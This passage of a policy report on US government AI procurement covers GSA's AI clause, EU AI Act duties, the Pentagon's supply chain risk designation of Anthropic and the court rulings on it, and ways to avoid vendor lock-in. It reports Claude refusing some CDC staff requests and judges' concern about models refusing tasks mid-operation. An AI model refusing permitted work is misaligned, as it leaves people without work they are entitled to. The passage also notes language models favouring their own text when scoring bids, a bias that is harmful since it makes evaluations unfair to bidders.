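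The government's right to test the system is the most valuable part of the clause for safety, and it has survived from the beginning. The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated tests on the deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, and required the contractor to provide the tools. The final clause keeps the right to test for bias, truthfulness and safety. Test results are much better evidence than a system card. But the clause doesn't require agencies to test, so an agency without testers gains little from it, and testing comes too late to help officials choose between bidders.

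Contractors must also warn the government within seven days of a change that makes a model's outputs more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. When they replace a model, the clause requires them to give notice and early access to the successor, so that an agency can test the new model before the old one is withdrawn. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this arrangement. The clause addresses the problem that Hart et al. described, since a supplier would break the contract by swapping in a cheaper model without notice. The March draft went further, requiring the system to record which model handled each request and why.

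The government doesn't have to show suppliers its benchmarks, and neither draft of the clause required it to (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Secrecy keeps companies from training their models on the questions, but it also keeps a supplier who fails from checking whether the test was fair. The final clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model whenever it likes. An official could use these terms to remove a disfavored supplier without naming a standard that anyone else could apply.

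Critics noticed the danger, though several welcomed the final text. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to pressure a vendor, but saw "less opportunity for political weaponization" than before. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized the dollar offers, said "Hallelujah" about the near disappearance of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, because the president's order remains in force.

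The cap on removal costs also weakens the clause, especially for orders at nominal prices. On a $2 million order, a supplier that fails badly enough to lose the contract pays at most $500,000 toward removing its system. On an order at Google's price of $0.47, it would pay at most about 12 cents, however much the removal costs the agency.

### The fight over open-weight models

The hardest question was who should be responsible for a model that its developer doesn't run. The parameters of an open-weight model are public, so a contractor can download it and run it on its own machines. The June proposal required contractors to pass obligations down to everyone in a model's supply chain, including its developer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the objections among more than 75 comments. Nvidia pointed out that a company publishing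 a model may have no contact with the government and never see its data. Such a company couldn't accept the obligations, so its model would be excluded from federal contracts.

Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, also objected. It said that holding a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control rested on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption," and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Both companies had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Palantir would have been liable. Both objections had some merit, but if neither the publisher nor the platform is responsible, the agency bears the whole risk of a bad model. Palantir can't retrain another company's model, but it decides which models to offer and can withdraw one that fails a test.

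GSA's final text partly meets each of them. The contractor that signs with the government stays responsible but only has to use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors. Obligations now pass down only to firms that handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) connects this change to Nvidia's request that obligations "follow the data". A company that only publishes a model appears to fall outside them.

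The clause still treats open-weight models less favorably than fully open ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor needn't pass foreign-control limits down to the maker of a fully open model, which has published the model's architecture, code and training data as well as its parameters. Open-weight models get no such exception. GSA may have a sound reason, since it is difficult to look for deliberate flaws in a model when nobody outside the company has seen its training data. But the difference hurts competition, because few companies publish their training data, and open-weight models are among the products small contractors are most likely to build on. BSA, a software industry group, had asked GSA to drop the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components altogether.

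GSA also narrowed a license in the March draft that would have let agencies use a model for "any lawful Government purpose". That wording came from a wider dispute over the limits suppliers set on the use of their models. GSA planned to add the final clause to its main catalog contracts in an update on November 6. The clause covers only language models, so it would not apply to fixed-rule software like MiDAS or to a program that spots damaged houses in aerial photographs.

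### European duties and model clauses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by what they do, so software that helps decide who gets public benefits is "high-risk" whatever kind of model it contains. A public body that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first use it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and register the system's use in an EU database. Under these rules, Tennessee's Medicaid program would have had to consider in advance the rare categories of disabled people whom its system missed.

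These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, unless the design changed significantly. An agency can therefore delay compliance costs by keeping its old system and supplier.

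Europe also relies on self-evaluation. A supplier must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but for most listed uses, including benefits, the supplier carries out this assessment itself. The Act also excludes software that runs only on rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered MiDAS.

Public buyers working with the European Commission have written model contract clauses that turn the EU AI Act's requirements into promises a buyer can enforce. They published the clauses in 2023 and revised them in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses require the supplier to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers still need an ordinary contract for price, liability and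 intellectual property.

The buyer can use these clauses now instead of waiting until 2027, and a small city gets legal drafting it couldn't afford alone. But the clauses leave the buyer to fill in details such as the level of accuracy it expects. GSA's clause also gives agencies the right to test truthfulness without setting a failing score, so a city official can't learn from either text what error rate to accept.

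### When AI scores the bids

Agencies that buy AI have also started using it to evaluate proposals. Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reports that the Pentagon is increasingly using AI in high-impact evaluations, and that a company has sued, alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in deciding a $450 million award. The complaint alone doesn't establish that the software changed the result.

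Software could make favoritism harder because it can apply the same instructions to every proposal, and an auditor can rerun it, which isn't possible with a human evaluator's first impression. But whoever writes the instructions has the same power as the friendly evaluator in the worked example. An official could adjust the wording and rerun the scores until A got its extra six points, and the file might include only the last run.

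A bidder might also gain an edge by drafting its proposal with the language model the agency uses for scoring. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to rate their own text above text that human judges considered equally good. The study used summaries rather than procurement documents, and the models it tested are now old, so the tendency may not carry over. An AI company whose own model helps score a competition would have a more obvious conflict of interest, especially if it or a partner is bidding.

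An agency can limit these risks by finalizing the software's instructions before it opens the bids, keeping a record of every run, and having a named official write the reasons for the award. It can also score the same proposals with a second company's model and investigate large differences. With these records, a judge in a case like the Army's could see whether the software's scores matched the criteria in the tender and whether anyone had changed the instructions.

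## Disputes over the limits suppliers set on government use

AI companies commonly restrict how customers may use their models. A small customer accepts these restrictions or buys elsewhere, but a government can use its contracts to change them. It can refuse to award or renew a contract unless the supplier drops a restriction. It can also exclude the supplier from public work, or threaten to, and that work may be worth far more than the contract in dispute.

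Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told a court that full exclusion, including a ban on dealing with defense contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum value per year.

Competitors learn from such a case what can happen to a company that keeps a restriction. Trade associations told the same court that their members feared similar treatment. If a company drops a restriction before negotiations begin, there is no dispute to report, so the public may never learn how many safety terms a government has changed in this way.

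### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while these restrictions were in force.

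In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

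Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

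At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal justification came afterward. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each citing a different law. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

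The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, a deadline that passed at the start of September. On September 10, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported Michael's statement that 90 percent of classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic. A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish within weeks. Press reports in October still described difficulty with mission-critical systems, so the remaining 10 percent may have been the hardest to move.

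### Two laws and two rulings

The first letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

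The second letter cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is broader, covering sabotage or manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but an agency head can act first if national security is urgently at stake. Challenges under this law must be filed in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, according to Anna Hickey of the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

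On March 26 Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the circuit judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a conflict.

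| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law targets covert sabotage | Yes, and the Pentagon had "ample support" |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it had no notice beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and could contest the decision |
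| Result | Designation struck down, with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had declared on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A week later, Michael was discussing only the risk from future versions. Lin considered that a real risk with many technology suppliers, not just Anthropic.

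She also found procedural errors. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. As evidence of motive, she relied on Hegseth's post attacking Anthropic's "rhetoric" and on Michael's complaint that the company had become hostile "through the press". She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

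The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. It held that the Pentagon had acted because of the disputed contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

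The government told the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The different definitions can explain why one court found a supply chain risk and the other did not, but not why the courts disagreed over speech and notice, since the Constitution sets those standards whichever law an official invokes. On those points, the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

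Their disagreement comes down to whether signing would have saved Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it would have, which supports the majority's view that the contract term was the cause. The ultimatum also makes the fear of sabotage look less genuine, because a signature would not stop a company that secretly meant to sabotage its product. In Lin's court, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon worried about tampering whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company.

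Outside lawyers have criticized the appeals ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms, although Congress's discussions point to other kinds of threat. He grants that legislative history doesn't settle a case. After the oral argument in May, months before the ruling, Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

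On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

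### The best arguments on each side

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove the head of a software company. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that courts should review national security claims but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

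Michael told the court that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for his charge that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the executive took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection.

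A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if no one interferes with it. This worry is more serious than the claim that Anthropic could alter a system in service, which did not hold up. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority gave weight to this kind of risk. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

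The Pentagon tests each Claude model on realistic tasks before approving it. These tests should reveal refusals on tasks that officials think to try, but they could miss a refusal that arises only in an unusual operation. That risk is a good reason to test more widely or choose another model, but it has little to do with Anthropic's two restrictions, which exist only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce them technologically and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude.

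Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have dropped the contract, as any customer can, but chose to punish an American company by labeling it a security risk and telling contractors to shun it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Michael's friendly email the day after the designation is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

A fair hearing would also have had practical value. Lin concluded that if officials had shown Anthropic their reasons first, the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to installed models. Anthropic learned those reasons only after suing. Even an official who thinks Anthropic was wrong about the restrictions has reason to want such a hearing, because a decision to remove a widely used system should rest on accurate facts.

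### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any company that signed one afterward presumably had to accept "any lawful use". Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are all available on the Pentagon's AI portal, for which the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions. This suggests that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the condition, though the Pentagon may have agreed to other safeguards with each of them.

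OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He accused both of lying about it. Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost its government business, so his memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's contract contains. Lin repeats his remarks without judging whether they were true.

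A safety layer is usually software that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. If OpenAI's works that way, it could stop a forbidden use directly, whereas Anthropic's restrictions depended on the Pentagon complying with them. It would also be closer to what the Pentagon told the courts it feared, a system that refuses a task mid-operation. Its effect would depend on who controls it and whether the Pentagon can switch it off. Outsiders can't properly compare the two approaches without the contract text.

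Some companies are also adapting their models, and Vincent describes the first wide deployments of leading models tuned for military work. Tuning can make a model better at military tasks or less likely to refuse them, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement which was the aim. Anthropic was not opposed to adapting its product, since it had done something similar with Claude Gov, its version for national security customers.

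Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

### Refusing a product and barring others from it

Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her order does not require it to use Anthropic's products. Hegseth's January order wasn't favoritism, even if its requirement was unwise, because it announced the requirement in advance and applied it to every bidder.

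Such a requirement can still reduce competition. Few companies build leading models, and each one that stays away leaves the Pentagon more dependent on the rest. The exclusion also has the same defect as favoritism if the Pentagon's real objection was Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found, but not on the majority's reading.

It is harder to say whether a buyer may stop others from using the product. The military has a good reason to apply an exclusion to contractors working on its sensitive systems, since a rejected component could otherwise return inside another firm's product. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves that kind of exclusion in place. After the first rulings in March and April, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

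Hegseth's February order went much further and barred contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this, but the Pentagon never withdrew the order. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers also said that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary Claude license to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately.

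Even an unlawful order can affect a supplier's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, although that agency has nothing to do with weapons. Lin added that the Pentagon could enforce such an order quietly by not hiring firms that deal with Anthropic. Those firms might never find out why they lost the work.

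Civilian agencies have gone back to buying from the company. GSA restored Claude on April 3, after Lin's first ruling, and still lists it for federal agencies, though the Pentagon treats the company as a security risk. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a model unsuitable for weapons may be fine for drafting letters.

### Who should set the limits

A rule of "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, argue in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. An agency might lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI makes it easy to combine them for millions of people at once. The Pentagon's claim to democratic authority is weaker here because Congress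 may never have considered whether to allow this kind of surveillance.

Supplier restrictions are a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic chose its two restrictions without input from voters or Congress. They bind only customers who accept them, and the Pentagon avoided them by moving its work to other companies. The restrictions may still have done some good by forcing a public argument about uses that officials had preferred to leave open.

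Europe hasn't settled the question by statute either. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act excludes defense entirely. A legislature that wanted to ban mass surveillance of its citizens, or to require a human decision before a weapon kills, could write the rule into law or make it a condition of every military AI contract. The rule would then apply whichever company won, and no supplier would lose business by insisting on it.

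## Buying so that a supplier can be replaced

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it could turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, but after six months it still hadn't moved all its classified AI work. Having other suppliers wasn't enough, because the military's systems were not ready for them. A buyer can prepare to switch suppliers before it signs a contract, but this takes money and time, which is probably why officials in a hurry don't do it.

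### Two suppliers at work

A buyer that keeps two suppliers working on similar tasks can replace either with one that already holds the security approvals and knows the users. This protects it against a steep renewal price, an outage or a sudden dispute. HHS had ChatGPT as well as Claude, which must have made it easier to start phasing out Claude when the president ordered it.

Keeping a second supplier can be expensive. Weapons makers' costs fall with practice, so splitting production slows the learning of both firms, and the second firm needs its own tools and tests. For years Congress paid for a second engine for the F-35 fighter against the Pentagon's wishes. GAO estimated in 2007 that continuing the program would cost another $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that competition would recover this if it cut engine costs by 10 to 12 percent, which GAO considered plausible based on earlier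 engine competitions. The Pentagon ended the program in 2011.

Buying from two suppliers can also raise the price by weakening competition. In *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* (1992), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao studied auctions in which two firms can bid for a whole job or for part of it. The price of a split award is the sum of two bids, so either firm can block it by asking too much for its share. This gives the firms a reason to make bids that suit them both.

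Suppose either of two firms could do a whole job for $100 million, or half of it for $45 million because the whole job strains its capacity. If the buyer offered only the whole job, the firms would bid each other down to about $100 million. Now suppose they can also bid for halves, and each asks $110 million for the whole and $55 million for half. The buyer splits the work for $110 million, and each firm earns $10 million. To win the whole job, a firm would have to bid below $110 million and would then earn less than $10 million, so neither undercuts the other, even if they never communicate. The buyer pays about $10 million more than in a winner-take-all auction, although the work costs the firms $10 million less.

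If half the job cost half as much, $50 million, the same reasoning would rule out a price above $100 million. Access to a language model is probably closer to this, since serving half as many users takes about half the computing. The main burden of adding a second AI supplier would then be the extra approvals and tests, not a higher price.

A buyer who promises each of two firms a fixed half of the work gives up price competition, because neither can lose. The US Air Force avoided this when it began splitting its fighter engine orders between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney in 1984. General Electric got about three-quarters of the first year's engines, and the Air Force decided the shares again in later years. Thomas Lyon's *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006), a study of US missile programs, found that using two sources lowered costs. But officials chose which missiles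 got a second source, and may have picked those where savings were most likely.

An agency buying AI could adjust each supplier's share of the work by sending more requests to whichever did better in the last round of tests. This is easier with software than with engines, because it doesn't require retooling a factory.

### From JEDI to JWCC

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to rely on a single supplier was JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials argued that one cloud would be simpler and more secure than several. They invited bids in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from President Trump, which the Pentagon denied. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and in July 2021 the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying it no longer met the department's needs.

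Oracle had also sued, partly over the decision to pick only one winner. The courts found a flaw in the Pentagon's legal justification for that decision, but Oracle lost because it could not have met an entry requirement on data centers.

In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), awarding contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. No company has a fixed share, and military offices must normally give all four a fair chance to compete for each order, with exceptions for urgent needs and for work only one of them can do. Oracle, which could not have qualified for JEDI, can now win orders.

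The new design removed much of the reason to sue, since a firm that loses one order can bid for the next. But the design doesn't prevent lock-in within an office, so the Pentagon can have four cloud suppliers while most of its offices use only one. If an office has built its software on Amazon's tools, its next order will probably suit Amazon, and it may be able to claim an exception.

### Work bought in modules

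A buyer can also split a system into parts and buy each one separately. An agency might have one contract for the model and others for data storage, the staff interface and testing. A poor supplier then puts only one part at risk, and smaller firms can bid.

US law has encouraged agencies to buy large IT systems in modules since 1996, and federal rules make a modular design a condition of the most generous funding for states' Medicaid systems. Public buyers in the EU must explain why if they don't divide a large contract into lots, and they may limit how many lots one firm can win.

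The evidence on splitting a system into modules is mixed. In 2015, California dropped a plan to replace its child welfare system through a single contract and split the work into modules, but it was still building the system ten years later. An agency that lacks the engineers to make the modules work together will hire a firm to do it, and that firm can become as hard to replace as a single supplier would have been. Modules also make it harder to assign blame. Michigan's MiDAS lacked information because of a fault in importing data. If separate firms had been responsible for the data and the decisions, each could have blamed the other.

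### USAi and GenAI.mil

A software layer between users and models lets an agency change the model without changing everything built around it. The US government runs two large platforms that offer several companies' models.

| | USAi | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any federal agency | About 3 million military staff, civilians and contractors |
| First suppliers | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (August 2025) | Google (December 2025) |
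| Suppliers in 2026 | The same four, plus xAI | Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Changing models | Within the same chat tool or programming interface | By opening another company's product |

Of the two, USAi is closer to a true layer. According to its website, agencies can connect their software to several companies' models through one interface and compare the models on a console. Model vendors can't access prompts, responses or uploaded documents, according to USAi's privacy policy. GSA chose to charge by use because it expected most employees to use the service lightly, and GAO reports that GSA structured prices so that agencies don't overpay for simple prompts.

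Now that agencies must pay for USAi, GSA justifies the platform mostly by the time it saves them. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, says that GSA handles "most of the boring work", meaning acquisition and testing, and saves agencies months of security approvals. An agency that uses USAi can therefore get access to a second model without starting its own approval from scratch.

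A common interface works best for the features that all the suppliers share. GSA's documentation for the USAi interface lists audio and structured output, meaning answers in a fixed format that other software can read, among its current limitations. An agency that needs either has a reason to buy directly from one supplier. Different suppliers may also depend on the same company. The documentation describes Microsoft's Azure filters on both the OpenAI and xAI models, so an agency that switched between those two might not avoid a problem at Microsoft.

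A shared layer such as USAi also gives its operator discretion over which models agencies can use. When USAi launched, GSA officials described their agency as a "curator of sorts" of the models, according to GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*. FedScoop reported that xAI, which makes Grok, was not among the first four suppliers. GSA removed Claude from the platform on the day Trump banned it, which took away the option for every agency at once. If GSA published the tests a model must pass, suppliers and agencies could check whether it was treating suppliers equally.

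GenAI.mil had one supplier for almost nine months. By July 2026 it had nearly 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the only leading model they could choose was Google's Gemini. OpenAI had announced in February that ChatGPT was coming (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). It went live on August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok arrived at the same time.

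A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Offering three products helps, but the ChatGPT version lets staff set up projects and custom assistants inside OpenAI's product, and they would probably have to rebuild these to use them in Gemini. The more they build, the less it helps to have a rival product available. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by keeping copies of each assistant's instructions and files outside the suppliers' products.

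### Rights to data, prompts, logs and trained models

Officials on some of the more established federal AI programs told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms. A replacement supplier with its own algorithm would still need the agency's records.

Logs are probably the most useful thing an agency can keep, apart from the underlying records. A benefits office that has kept a model's answers and its staff's corrections can run a rival's model on the same claims and see within days which model makes fewer mistakes. Without the logs, it has to build a test from scratch before the old contract ends. But logs contain personal information that the agency must protect.

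When an agency pays a company to train a closed model further on the agency's files, the customized part usually works only with that company's model. Even if the contract gives the agency ownership of that part, the agency may be unable to use it with another supplier. The agency is better off securing the training examples, which it can use to train another company's model.

An agency can buy data rights most cheaply before it awards the contract, while suppliers are still competing. Suppliers may charge more for giving up these rights, and an agency can overpay for ones it will never use. After struggling with data rights, officials on the Maven program wrote more specific terms into each later round of contracts.

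### Later prices and a practiced exit

An agency can ask for a ceiling on renewal prices while suppliers are still competing for the contract. GSA's 2026 discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic protect agencies less than a ceiling would, because the companies can raise the list price. If a service's list price rises from $10 to $14, an agency with a 50% discount pays $7 instead of $5. With a ceiling of $5.50, it would pay no more than $5.50.

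The price ceiling has to cover successor models too, or a supplier can retire the cheap model and offer a better, more expensive one. It should be a maximum rather than a fixed price, because an agency with a fixed price would overpay if the market price fell. A supplier that accepts a ceiling takes on the risk of rising costs, so it may ask for a higher price at the start.

The other protection is to practice switching suppliers. An agency could move a small share of its work to a second supplier's model every few months, record how long this took and what broke, and write the results into its exit plan. Officials would then learn how difficult switching is before renewal talks begin, in time to use this in bargaining. They would also find people who can carry out the switch.

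The best precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks and insurers to keep tested exit plans for technology services that support their critical functions. Public bodies that buy AI have no general duty of this kind.

### Open-weight models on government machines

If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't raise the price, withdraw the model or change it without notice, and any firm with the right skills can maintain it. The agency can also keep using the exact version it tested, which helps with safety.

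An agency that runs an AI system in-house needs computers, security staff and engineers, and it gives up the strongest closed models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. GSA's AI clause narrows the choice further by restricting foreign-controlled models. Running the system in-house also doesn't end dependence on contractors. According to GAO, when the Air Force developed its own chatbot for the Defense Department, it bought support for the work as a service.

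An open-weight model can be worth having even if an agency seldom uses it. If it handles a task almost as well as the paid service, the agency can point to it as a real alternative in renewal talks and switch to it if the supplier leaves. This makes most sense for routine work such as sorting letters, which doesn't need the best available model.

### The April 2025 memo on lock-in

US agencies already have instructions to buy this way. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, tells them to look for obstacles to leaving a supplier during product demonstrations, and to ask bidders for data and model portability and clear licensing and pricing terms. Contracts must include terms against lock-in and must permanently bar the supplier from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without explicit consent. When an agency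 decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier to plan the transfer of its data.

OMB also suggests rewarding bidders who avoid minimum spending requirements, tying arrangements and exclusive discounts. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* had proposed related terms in 2024, including a ban on fees for moving data out and a duty on cloud companies to treat outside customers no worse than their own AI units. Eyre argued that contracting officers already had the power to require most of these terms.

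The memo has three large gaps. It doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system, or to the intelligence agencies, although defense accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts. It also excludes AI embedded in common commercial software such as word processors. And it covers only tenders issued from about the end of September 2025 and renewals after that date. GSA's first $1 offers came in August 2025, just before the memo took effect.

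The memo also gives agencies a lot of discretion. They must include terms that "address" lock-in, but the protections "can vary", so one sentence on data formats might be enough. The memo sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it. Nor does it ask them to practice switching suppliers, and it is late to start planning a switch after deciding to end a contract.

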